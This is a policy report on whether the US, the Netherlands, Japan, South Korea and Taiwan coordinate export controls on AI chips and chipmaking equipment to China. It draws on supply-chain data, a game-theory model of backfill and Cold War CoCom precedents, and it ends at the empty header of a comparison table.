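# Do the countries and companies that control the supply of AI chips hold together on export controls?

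## Who controls the supply of AI chips, and how export rules reach foreign firms

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the many multiplications needed to train and run AI models. No country makes one alone. American companies design most of them, a Taiwanese company manufactures them, South Korean and American companies supply the memory, and the factories use machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China of the best accelerators and the machines for making them, arguing that China would use them for weapons and mass surveillance. The other four governments also restrict sales, under their own rules. A Chinese buyer who cannot get a machine from one supplier will try the next, so the restrictions work only to the extent that the suppliers and their governments cooperate.

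### From design to data centre

Nvidia, based in California, designs AI accelerators, as does its smaller American rival AMD. According to TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026), Nvidia is the largest source of demand for the special memory that accelerators need, while demand from Google, which designs accelerators for itself, is growing fastest. Because these companies are American, the US government can block their sales of finished chips without anyone else's help.

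Engineers lay out chips in specialised software, most of it from the American firms Synopsys and Cadence and from Siemens EDA, a German-owned business run from the United States. Customers unlock these programs with digital keys that expire. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, clarified in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) that a key falls under the same controls as the program it unlocks. An export licence requirement can therefore also cover the renewal of software that a Chinese firm installed years ago.

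The design then goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. TSMC of Taiwan had 75 percent of the foundry market in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research (2026), compared with 6 percent for Samsung and 5 percent for SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry. Those shares include cheap chips for cars and appliances, so they probably understate TSMC's share of AI chip production. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that demand for AI processors kept two generations of TSMC's advanced production lines fully booked. Samsung also has advanced lines, but its newest process still produces too few working chips.

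Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, make nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50 percent of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent. A year earlier SK Hynix had 64 percent and Samsung 15, and Counterpoint expects Samsung to take the lead in 2027, as 凤凰网科技 reported in *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026). In the third quarter, the Chinese memory maker CXMT had 9 percent of the market for DRAM, the broader class of memory that includes HBM, but it does not appear in Counterpoint's HBM ranking.

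TSMC or a specialist packaging company joins the processor and memory into one unit, which a server maker builds into a machine for the data centre. If the data centre is in China, the last step is getting a US licence. In early December 2026, the US government was still deciding case by case on licences for the H200, a chip one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

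Every factory along this route needs equipment to print, etch, coat, measure and test chips. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* values the market for this equipment at $136.2 billion for the year and attributes $27.5 billion of it, about a fifth, to the Dutch company ASML. The next four largest suppliers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* gives a larger figure of €32.7 billion in total sales, probably because TechInsights leaves out the servicing of machines already in customers' factories.

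ASML makes lithography machines, which print the circuit pattern on a chip with light. Its most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). An older kind, immersion DUV, shines deep ultraviolet light through a layer of water. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* puts the company's share at 100 percent of EUV and about 83 percent of all lithography, with 48 EUV and 131 immersion machines shipped in 2025. Immersion machines still print most of the layers on every advanced chip, and a factory without EUV can use them to make fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times, at higher cost. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) credits the controls with keeping EUV out of China but objects that SMIC and its main customer, Huawei, still acquire immersion machines.

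### One supplier or several

A chokepoint is a product or service needed for advanced AI chips that only a few suppliers can provide. The fewer the suppliers, the harder it is for a buyer to get around a refused export licence. EUV machines have only one supplier, in the Netherlands, so no rival can fill an order if the Dutch government refuses a licence. Two other steps are almost as concentrated. Tokyo Electron had 91 percent of the 2025 market for coater/developers, which spread a light-sensitive film on the silicon and develop it after exposure, according to the investor site Envalith. TSMC holds a similar position in making the most advanced processors, though Samsung and Intel want to take market share from it.

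Other steps have competitors in different countries. Applied Materials and Lam Research compete with Tokyo Electron in etching and deposition machines. *ASML Keeps Lock on EUV Lithography for AI Chip Boom* lists Nikon and Canon of Japan and SMEE of China as ASML's competitors in DUV, though only Nikon is an established rival in immersion DUV. The three HBM suppliers are based in only two countries, South Korea and the United States.

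Where several countries compete, a government that bars a sale on its own may simply move it to a foreign supplier, an effect the trade calls backfill. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* (2026) argues that this is happening now, because American firms may not sell to or service Chinese chip factories while their Dutch and Japanese competitors often may. The Foundation is campaigning for tighter equipment rules and makes the strongest version of the case, but backfill does occur. It can also come from suppliers inside China. TechInsights found that Chinese equipment makers gained business as foreign ones pulled back, and no agreement among the five governments would prevent that.

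Even a sole supplier like ASML depends on others. It buys from about 5,100 companies, and Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) lists two German firms, Zeiss and Trumpf, among the key ones. A government that controls an indispensable part has some power over the whole machine, and the United States has based much of its export law on this.

### What an export licence is

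An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer. Under US rules, an exporter first checks whether the item falls under US jurisdiction. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, this jurisdiction includes anything located in the United States and anything of US origin, wherever it is. Whether an item under US jurisdiction needs a licence depends on its code on a control list, the destination country, the buyer, and the intended use.

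If the exporter needs a licence, the outcome depends on licensing policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless there is a special reason to approve, while under case-by-case review they weigh each sale and may approve many. Two governments could therefore publish identical lists of controlled machines but allow very different numbers of them to be exported.

Some controls apply to named buyers. Exporters need a licence to ship specified goods to companies and institutions on the US government's Entity List. On 2 December 2024 the government added 140 names connected with advanced chipmaking, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Suppliers can still sell to unlisted Chinese factories, such as those that make chips for washing machines, but a listed company can set up an unlisted one to do its buying. A control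 on the whole country closes that route because it covers every buyer there, but it also blocks sales that raised no concern.

A control on end use falls between a control on named companies and a control on a whole country. It covers any factory in China that makes advanced chips, and the exporter must find out what the factory makes. BIS uses all three methods, and it requires a licence for a list of advanced machines going anywhere in China. The Foundation for American Innovation's description of the American equipment controls of 2022 as aimed at specific companies is therefore too simple.

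### How US law reaches a Dutch or Japanese machine

American law can apply in two ways to a lithography machine assembled in the Netherlands, even though the machine is neither in the United States nor of US origin.

One is the de minimis threshold, the share of controlled US content above which a foreign-made product falls under US export rules. The general threshold for China is 25 percent; for a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea, it is 10 percent. Exporters calculate the share by dividing the value of the controlled US content by the value of the whole product. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* count US content as controlled only if it would itself need a licence, or a formal exception from one, to go to the same destination.

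Suppose a Japanese machine sells for $60 million and contains $20 million of American parts, of which $12 million would need a licence for China. Those $12 million of controlled parts are 20 percent of the machine's price, so the sale to China is outside US jurisdiction. If the controlled parts came to $18 million, the share would be 30 percent, and the maker would have to check whether it needed an American licence. It could also look for a Japanese supplier for some of those parts.

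For the most sensitive machines, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has removed the minimum amount of American content needed for its rules to apply. Since December 2024, one controlled American chip has been enough to bring certain listed chipmaking tools bound for China under the rules, unless an exemption applies. An older provision removes the minimum for a class of immersion lithography machine going to advanced chip production, but only if the country that first exported the machine does not control it. A footnote in BIS's *§ 734.4 De minimis U.S. content* records that Japan put such machines on its own control list on 23 July 2023. An ally could thus keep this American rule from applying to its companies by writing a similar rule itself.

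The other route is the foreign direct product rule, which depends on how a product was made rather than on the value of its American parts. The rule has several versions, including two for chipmaking equipment that the Bureau of Industry and Security added in December 2024. One covers advanced tools going to China or other countries under a US arms embargo, and the other covers a wider range of tools for certain companies on the Entity List. A foreign machine can fall under the rule because its maker directly used American technology or software, because the plant that built it relies on equipment derived from American technology, or because it contains a part from such a plant.

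The last condition covers almost everything. A lithography machine, for example, needs chips to run its motors and sensors. If a foundry in Taiwan made those chips, it very likely owns at least one American tool for etching or measuring, and BIS presumes that every chip in the world has passed through a factory with such a tool. One ordinary chip from any country is therefore enough to raise what BIS calls a red flag, which the exporter has to resolve before shipping.

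The same reasoning applies to the accelerators. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued direct product rules for advanced chips and supercomputers, so TSMC has to consider American law when a Chinese customer sends it a design. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out how foundries and packaging firms should check their customers. BIS added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the controls in December 2024, which brought the two Korean memory makers further into the American licensing system.

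Washington then exempted much of the trade it had claimed the power to control. Under the December 2024 equipment rules, machines shipped from certain allied countries generally need no US licence, unless the seller has a Chinese parent company. When the rules were published, the exempt countries included the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea or Taiwan. BIS said the exempt governments belong to multilateral export control regimes and have the power to control the key machines themselves. The rules had little immediate effect on ASML and Tokyo Electron, but both companies' sales to China now depend partly on a US exemption that BIS can withdraw. The MATCH Act, a bill now before Congress, would put a deadline on that exemption.

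### The main dates

- 7 October 2022: BIS restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.
- 23 July 2023: Japan's controls on advanced chipmaking equipment take effect.
- 1 September 2023: the Netherlands begins to require licences for advanced immersion DUV machines.
- October 2023: BIS widens its rules on both chips and equipment.
- 2 December 2024: BIS issues the two equipment direct product rules and controls HBM.
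- April to August 2025: Washington halts sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then allows them for a 15 percent fee, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025).
- 2 April 2026: Representative Michael Baumgartner introduces the MATCH Act.
- July 2026: Beijing denounces a move to put three export-control measures into the annual US defence bill, Chow reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).
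- 30 November 2026: five EU governments back Dutch opposition to the MATCH Act, according to Xinhua.
- 3 December 2026: the last Senate chairman whose consent was needed agrees to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill, Faisal writes; Congress has yet to vote.

### Four tests of alignment

From here on, alignment means the degree to which governments restrict the same items, for the same buyers, with the same licensing policy, at about the same time. Two governments can match on one of these four points and differ on another.

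Two countries may both control a lithography machine, but if only one controls its spare parts and repairs, a Chinese factory can keep its existing machines running. Countries' controls also differ on buyers when one government bars sales to a company that another has never listed, or when one covers a whole country and another covers only a few factories in it.

Licensing policy is harder to see than the control lists, because governments publish the lists but rarely their individual licensing decisions. The Foundation for American Innovation contrasts the American presumption of denial with the Dutch practice of reviewing each case, and with Japan's 2023 rules, which require a licence for every destination but don't amount to an embargo on any. The wording alone doesn't determine how much gets through, since a case-by-case system that refuses nearly everything could be tighter in practice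 than a strict rule with generous exceptions.

Timing is the easiest to measure. The Foundation counts nine to eleven months between the first American equipment controls and the Japanese and Dutch ones, which fits the dates above. Chinese chipmakers could use those months to stock up on machines that can make chips for years.

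## What theory and Cold War cases predict about supplier alliances

Allied governments can all agree that China should not have a machine and still fail to stop its sale. This is a collective-action problem, because they all gain if they all restrict sales, but each country does better if it leaves the restrictions to the others. The Western allies faced this problem for more than forty years in CoCom, the committee that coordinated their technology controls against the communist states.

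### A two-country example

Suppose countries A and B each have a company that makes the same kind of machine. If both sell to China, each country's payoff is 0. A country that restricts its company loses 10 in sales. If restrictions keep China from getting the machine anywhere, both countries gain 12 in security, regardless of which one lost sales.

If both countries restrict, each gains 12 in security and loses 10 in sales, for a net gain of 2. If only A restricts, B's company picks up A's lost orders, which is called backfill. China still gets its machines, so neither country gains any security. A loses 10 and B gains 6, which is less than A lost, perhaps because B's factories can't fill every order.

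| | B restricts | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −10, B gets 6 |
| A sells | A gets 6, B gets −10 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If A restricts, B gets 6 by selling and 2 by restricting. If A sells, B gets 0 by selling and −10 by restricting. So B sells in either case, and A does too, by the same reasoning. Each ends up with 0, when each would have had 2 if both had restricted.

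A country gains 6 − 2 = 4 by breaking an agreement to restrict if the other country keeps it. A penalty above 4 for selling, or a side payment above 4 for restricting, removes that temptation, but each country may still fear being the only one to restrict. If the penalty is 5 and B expects A to sell anyway, B gets −5 by selling and −10 by restricting, so B still sells. Only a penalty above 10 would make a country restrict regardless of what the other does. With a smaller penalty, governments also need a way to know that their partners are really refusing licences.

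If B had no company, A would be the sole supplier and backfill would be impossible. A would lose 10 by restricting but gain 12 in security, leaving it 2 ahead without anyone's help. B would also gain 12 and lose nothing. But if A valued the security gain at 7 rather than 12, it would lose 3 by restricting, and B would have a good reason to pay or threaten A to restrict.

EUV lithography fits the sole-supplier case, and Tokyo Electron's coater/developers and TSMC's most advanced production come close. Etching and deposition machines fit the backfill case. Immersion DUV falls in between, because Nikon could take some of ASML's orders, but probably not many quickly. Backfill is also possible in principle for high-bandwidth memory. But in a shortage like that of 2026, a memory maker can sell what it withholds from China to someone else, so restricting costs it much less than 10. CSIS's *New Momentum,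 Old Problems* attributes that shortage mostly to AI data centres.

According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, Chinese etching and deposition machines are at or near the level that advanced chips require, but Chinese lithography is well short of it. If Chinese machines cut the security gain from 12 to 8, both countries lose 2 by restricting, even with perfect cooperation.

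### Pressure, leadership and control of hubs

Political scientists disagree about what stops allies from free-riding on sanctions. *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, by Martin, argues that one state usually takes the lead in organising sanctions and draws in the others by linking the sanctions to another matter they care about, through a threat or a side payment. The allies may not believe the threat or the promise, however. Martin's 1992 book, *Coercive Cooperation*, tested the argument against 99 cases of sanctions since 1945 and concluded that credible commitments win cooperation. A leader gains credibility by bearing costs of its own and by working through an international institution. On this account, American demands on ASML are more persuasive when American companies are also giving up sales to China.

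*Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner 2000) disputes Martin's assumption that cooperation is worth having. Of 110 observations in the standard data set, 61 involved no cooperation with the leading state and 10 involved significant cooperation. In those 10, the sanctioning countries accounted for an average of 56 percent of the target's trade, compared with 18 percent where the leader acted alone. Yet repeated statistical tests had found either no link between cooperation and success or a negative one. Drezner attributes this to backsliding. Governments join an informal coalition, their exporters complain, and they gradually relax the sanctions, so the target can wait. Coalitions backed by an international organisation hold up better, which is consistent with Martin's point about institutions.

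These results apply only partly to chips. Drezner measured whether the target made concessions, but equipment controls are mainly meant to deny China a product. If China goes five years without EUV machines, the controls have done much of what their supporters wanted. Backsliding would hurt either kind of policy.

Michael Mastanduno, the main historian of CoCom, puts more weight on American leadership. His *Trade as a strategic weapon* (1988) studies how Washington sought European support for economic warfare in the early 1950s. Some officials in the Commerce and Defense departments proposed coercing the allies, but the State Department opposed this and prevailed. The Korean War then made European governments more willing to cooperate. Once their fear eased, they wanted shorter lists, and in 1954 CoCom cut its three industrial lists from 474 entries to 252. In return, the allies tacitly agreed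 to improve enforcement of the remaining controls, and they did so. His *Economic Containment* follows the committee to 1990.

*International Institutions and Economic Sanctions* (1995), a review of books by Mastanduno and Martin, accepts that American leadership helped but objects that Mastanduno looks only at American power. Changes in the relative strength of all the members might explain some of the same ups and downs in cooperation. American leadership and European fear of the Soviet Union also both increased in 1950, when the Korean War began, so their effects in that episode can't be separated.

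Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) starts instead from the structure of the world economy, in which global networks tend to grow around a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based service banks use to send each other payment instructions. About 500 firms used it in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions by 2016, so exclusion became very damaging. A state needs domestic institutions that can use such a position, and states that share the hubs may have to coordinate. The American direct product rule works in a similar way, with American chipmaking tools as the hub.

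Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, argues that controlling a hub makes a state more likely to try coercion but no more likely to succeed. Under the first Trump administration, American financial sanctions won no concessions from Iran or Venezuela, although the threat of secondary sanctions did work on European allies. The United States may therefore find it easier to coerce its allies than its opponents.

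Each bank that joins SWIFT makes it more useful to the others, which keeps rivals out. ASML's position in lithography rests more on accumulated skill and a huge cost of entry, which China can try to match. Farrell and Newman report that the American decision to cut off supplies to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE led Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. They add that allies are the most likely to build alternatives if they come to think that Washington is abusing its position.

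### CoCom, 1949 to 1994

The allies completed the framework for CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, in November 1949, and it began work in Paris in January 1950. It had no treaty and possibly no written agreement. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes how it worked. The members were most of the NATO countries and, from 1953, Japan. They kept common lists of weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods with military uses, and each government enforced the lists under its own law.

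A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item needed an exception. Its government took the request to a weekly meeting, where every member had to agree. One country could therefore block another's sale, which no ally can formally do today. Unanimity also made the lists hard to change, since a single member could keep an old item on or a new one off.

Members approved the great majority of requests. In 1977 they considered 1,087 and rejected 31, and the United States objected to 30 of those. The approval rate probably makes the system look looser than it was, because governments had little reason to submit hopeless requests. But governments settled some of the hardest cases privately, outside the committee, as Britain did when it first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China.

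The United States was the strictest member and also asked for the most exceptions, 419 of the 1,087 in 1977. American companies led the world in computers, which made up 63 percent of the value approved that year. The value of approved exceptions had risen from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million by then. French officials complained of hypocrisy and suspected that countries blocked each other's sales for commercial reasons. American executives thought the French, West Germans and Japanese were evading the rules, usually on circumstantial or anecdotal evidence.

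When one ally blocked a sale, a company in another allied country could take it. In July 1978 President Carter refused the American company Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to Tass, the Soviet news agency. A French company got the contract. Carter reversed the refusal in April 1979.

American aid doesn't fully explain why CoCom lasted. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe $6.3 billion in aid, while trade between Western and Eastern Europe came to $1.8 billion. A 1951 law, the Battle Act, allowed Washington to end aid to countries that shipped restricted goods, but no president did so. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, yet CoCom continued for almost four more decades. In 1979 officials in Bonn and Paris complained about American delays, but most still found the committee useful. The Japanese government also found the CoCom list useful as a polite way to refuse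 Moscow or Beijing.

Lind and Mastanduno (2025) are gloomier. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, they argue that control regimes expand over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages defection, and that CoCom failed to keep key technologies from the Soviet Union. The number of items on CoCom's embargo list didn't grow steadily. It fell from 285 in January 1952 to 118 in July 1958 and stood at 149 in 1976, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. But counting items is a crude measure, since one entry can cover a whole class of technology. The leaks are easier to document, and the best known involved a Japanese and a Norwegian company.

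### The pipeline and the submarine propellers

In December 1981 the Polish government declared martial law. President Reagan responded by barring American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 his administration extended the ban to the companies' foreign subsidiaries and to European firms that used American designs under licence. The administration barely consulted its allies, according to ChinaTalk. European governments sympathised with Reagan over Poland but rejected the claim that American law bound companies in Europe, and they told those companies to keep supplying the pipeline. Reagan withdrew the sanctions in November.

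The administration threatened European firms with real losses, but it still failed. In the two-country example, a penalty protects an agreement from which both sides gain, and the Europeans saw no such gain here. They wanted Soviet gas to reduce their dependence on Middle Eastern oil, and for them the security benefit of stopping the pipeline was close to zero or even negative. Reagan had also lifted an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union the year before. By Martin's reasoning, that damaged American credibility because Washington was asking Europeans for a sacrifice that it had just excused its own farmers from making.

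The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair turned out differently. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape ship propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the control systems. CoCom rules prohibited the sale, so Toshiba Machine told the Japanese authorities that the equipment was a simpler model. A former employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it to CoCom in 1985, and the story became public in 1987.

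American officials said the machines had helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines. How much they helped is uncertain, because Soviet submarines had begun getting quieter before the machines could have made much difference. Congress was furious, and several members smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. A 1988 trade law banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years and excluded both parent companies from US government contracts. Congress had considered a much broader ban on Toshiba's products, but American companies that relied on Toshiba's parts lobbied against it, and the final law contained wide exemptions.

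Neither ally defied Washington this time. Japan prosecuted Toshiba Machine and increased its penalties for illegal exports, Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and Norway closed down the trading company. The United States was penalizing firms that had broken rules their own governments already accepted, whereas in 1982 it had penalized firms that were obeying their governments. Two cases can't prove the theory, but this difference fits it well. The affair also shows that identical control lists are not enough, since Japan's list already covered the machines but its officials believed a false description of them.

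### Where the comparison with today breaks down

The largest difference is trade. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* points out that the Soviet and Chinese economies were largely cut off from the West by choice during the Cold War, which made controls easier to run. China is now a major customer of the companies that the controls affect. In the example, the cost of restricting is closer to 10 today, compared with perhaps 2 or 3 for most industries during the Cold War. China can also raise that cost by withholding minerals and parts that the allies need, which the Soviet Union mostly could not do. CSET's *From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence* considers Washington and Beijing far more evenly matched than the Cold War rivals were.

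The sense of threat also differs from the Cold War. Soviet troops were stationed in the middle of Germany, while China is far from the Netherlands. In 1979 some West German officials worried that Japan would be careless about exports to Eastern Europe because it felt safe from such distant countries.

No institution has taken CoCom's place. The Wassenaar Arrangement, set up in 1996 with Russia among its founding members, maintains common lists but gives no member a veto over another's sales. The Dutch and Japanese governments both controlled chipmaking equipment outside Wassenaar in 2023, so CSIS overstates the difficulty when it says they cannot control such items on their own. But acting outside the arrangement takes more political effort and leaves a government more exposed to Chinese anger.

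Other differences favour the alliance. Cold War buyers could often turn to neutral Sweden or Switzerland, but no neutral country makes an EUV machine. American parts and tools now run through almost the whole chip industry, so a threat to cut off a foreign company is far more serious than it was in 1982. ChinaTalk adds that the pipeline order surprised the allies, whereas the United States has been negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese over equipment for years. It also argues that current American demands, including the threats in the MATCH Act, endanger the profits of particular companies and not the energy supply of whole countries. This is a good reason to expect less resistance than in 1982, though allies may still object to the claim of American jurisdiction itself, which was much of what angered them then.

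### Four predictions

If the theories and the Cold War cases carry over to chips, four things should be true:

1. Alignment should be closest where there is one supplier, as with EUV, and weakest where companies in several countries compete, as in etching and deposition. Equally loose controls on EUV, or tight joint controls on etching tools without American pressure, would count against this.
2. Without a body like CoCom, the allies' control lists should become more alike than their licensing decisions, their enforcement or their treatment of repairs and spare parts. Agreements should also loosen when American attention moves elsewhere.
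3. When Washington allows its own companies to sell restricted products to China, allied governments should become less willing to tighten their rules, and their companies should cite the American sales as a reason to be let off.
4. American threats against a foreign company should work fairly well where its government already accepts the restriction. Where the government considers the sale legitimate, it should defend the company and contest American jurisdiction, even if the company itself would rather comply.

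## How the five governments' rules compare

CoCom's members worked from common lists. Today each government writes its own, and the theory predicts that these lists will become more alike than the decisions officials make under them. The published rules are good evidence about the lists and their dates but weak evidence about those decisions.

### The American rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024

The first American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), restricted advanced AI chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking machines, as well as other goods meant for supercomputers or advanced chip factories. It also required American citizens, residents and companies to get permission before supporting advanced chip production in China, even with foreign machines. The rule took effect in three steps between 7 and 21 October 2022,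 according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS imposes significant new export controls on China regarding semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022). Dutch trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher wrote in a letter to the lower house of parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2022), that the rule affected Dutch companies indirectly, through their American subsidiaries and staff.

BIS issued three more rules on 17 October 2023, which Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) summarises. The 2022 equipment list had covered only deposition machines. The new list, which took effect on 17 November, added lithography, etching and inspection machines, according to JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* (2023). Exporters needed a licence to ship the listed machines to Macau or to any country under an American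 arms embargo, including China. BIS required licences to ship AI chips to a larger group of countries, to make it harder for Chinese buyers to get the chips through intermediaries.

The new controls of December 2024 cover 24 types of equipment and three types of software tool, according to the law firm Thompson Hine. BIS also applied special restrictions on foreign-made goods to 16 entries on the Entity List, nine new and seven already listed, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). For these 16 buyers, the United States also claims authority over less advanced foreign machines that its rules don't cover for China as a whole.

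The December package controls HBM stacks whose bandwidth density, the data a stack moves per second divided by its area, exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted that every stack then in production exceeded this limit. Officials presume they will deny a licence if the buyer is Chinese, but presume they will approve one for a site in China that belongs to a non-Chinese company. HBM already joined to a processor falls under the chip rules instead.

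The United States also tries to stop China from building its own chipmaking equipment. Exporters need a licence to send China any item on the American control list, even an ordinary one, if the buyer will use it to develop or produce such equipment.

### Which allies Washington exempted

The US country-wide direct product rule of December 2024 exempts equipment shipped from 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and Germany but not South Korea or Taiwan. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024), a copy of the relevant page of the US regulations, listed the same 33 countries in December 2025.

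The official reason, membership of the multilateral control regimes, explains why Taiwan is missing, since its diplomatic status keeps it out of them. It explains South Korea's absence less well, because South Korea has belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement since 1996. Washington may have doubted that South Korea would follow Japan and the Netherlands in controlling machines outside the Wassenaar list, though most of the 33 countries had not done so either.

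A country outside the group can gain an exemption from the rule by adopting equivalent controls, which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as putting the item on the national control list and applying the same licence review policy. The rule exempts the Netherlands and Japan by name, so they don't have to meet this standard. If they had to, the Dutch policy of reviewing licences case by case would probably fail it.

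For sales to the 16 singled-out buyers, American licence requirements depend on where the machine ships from and where the seller has its headquarters. A company shipping from South Korea needs a licence for one class of machines, which includes older immersion DUV, and only if South Korea lacks equivalent controls. A Taiwanese company shipping from Taiwan needs one for a much wider range of machines. A Dutch or Japanese company shipping from Taiwan needs one only for the narrower class, but its home country's exemption doesn't fully cover those shipments.

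To allow for backfill, officials also review licence applications case by case if a foreign machine does the same job and needs no American licence, unless the buyer's entry on the Entity List requires a different kind of review. The exemption for Japanese and Dutch machines could therefore help a Korean or Taiwanese rival get a licence.

### The Dutch rules

The Dutch cabinet adopted a special framework for chip technology in December 2020, almost two years before the first American rule. Schreinemacher's 2022 letter lists its three aims: to keep Dutch goods out of weapons and other unwanted uses, to avoid unwanted strategic dependence, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. The third aim can count for or against a sale, since refusing the sale protects know-how but allowing it helps pay for research.

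On 8 March 2023 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced export licence requirements for the most advanced immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines and some deposition equipment. In the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023) she said she would also propose these controls to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but she expected little from it because its members decide by consensus, so Russia could block the proposal. Other EU countries could copy the Dutch list, but she doubted that many would, since few have companies that make such machines.

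The Dutch regulation, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders*, appeared in the government gazette (Staatscourant, 2023) on 30 June 2023 and took effect on 1 September. It requires a licence from the minister to export the listed equipment from the Netherlands to any country outside the EU. The list includes lithography and deposition machines, as well as pellicles, the thin films that keep dust off the patterned masks in EUV machines. It also covers specially designed parts, software and technology.

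Two numbers determine whether a DUV machine is on the list. The first is the smallest feature it can print. The regulation calculates this as 0.25 times the wavelength of the light, divided by the numerical aperture of the lens (a measure of how wide a cone of light it can focus). ASML's immersion machines use 193-nanometre light and have an aperture of 1.35, which gives about 36 nanometres, under the limit of 45. A machine without the water layer, with an aperture of 0.93, comes out at about 52 and needs no licence. The second number is overlay, the error in placing one pattern on top of another. In 2023 the regulation covered only machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less.

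Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024) tightened the Dutch rules by raising that limit to 2.40 nanometres from 7 September 2024. The rules now cover two older ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i, for which the company had previously needed American licences. ASML (2024) announced that it would now apply to the Dutch government for licences instead, since the American rule does not apply when the exporting country has its own control.

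In April 2025 the Dutch government added to its export controls more deposition equipment, cleaning and inspection machines, and software for designing DUV masks. Since then ASML has also needed a licence to export upgrades that make its controlled immersion machines at least 1 percent faster, under Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2025).

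Part of the Dutch list then became EU law, and since 15 November 2025 every member state has had to control the most advanced immersion machines, EUV pellicles and some deposition equipment. Staatscourant's *Intrekking van de Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen* (2025) shows that the older immersion machines, the speed upgrades and most of the other 2025 additions stayed on the national list. Schreinemacher's doubts about the rest of Europe had proved too pessimistic, though EU adoption took more than two years.

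### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Japan's July 2023 list has 23 items: eleven for deposition, four for lithography, three for etching, three for cleaning, one for heat treatment and one for inspection. It covers more chipmaking steps than the first Dutch list because Japanese companies make machines for more of them. Exporters need a licence for every destination, but they can use simpler bulk licences for about forty friendly countries and regions, including South Korea and Taiwan. Sales to China need individual approval. Japan added further chip and quantum-computing items in September 2024 and late May 2025.

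The United States has sometimes followed its allies. In September 2024, BIS issued a rule controlling advanced technologies. The rule's title describes these controls as consistent with those that international partners had implemented.

South Korea's list of strategic goods mostly follows the international regimes, so it leaves out much of the equipment that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands added on their own. A separate law controls transfers of designated "national core technologies", including some memory technology. This law protects Korean know-how from competitors but doesn't restrict sales of finished HBM. The factories that Samsung and SK Hynix run in China depend on American waivers.

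Taiwan copies the regimes' lists into its own catalogue of strategic high-tech goods and keeps a separate list of chipmaking machines that need a permit for mainland China. In June 2025 it added 601 organisations to its list of restricted buyers, including Huawei and SMIC. The United States had put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019 and SMIC in December 2020. Taiwan's delay mattered less for Huawei's most advanced chips, because American direct product rules had already stopped TSMC from making them by the end of 2020.

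### The rules side by side

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
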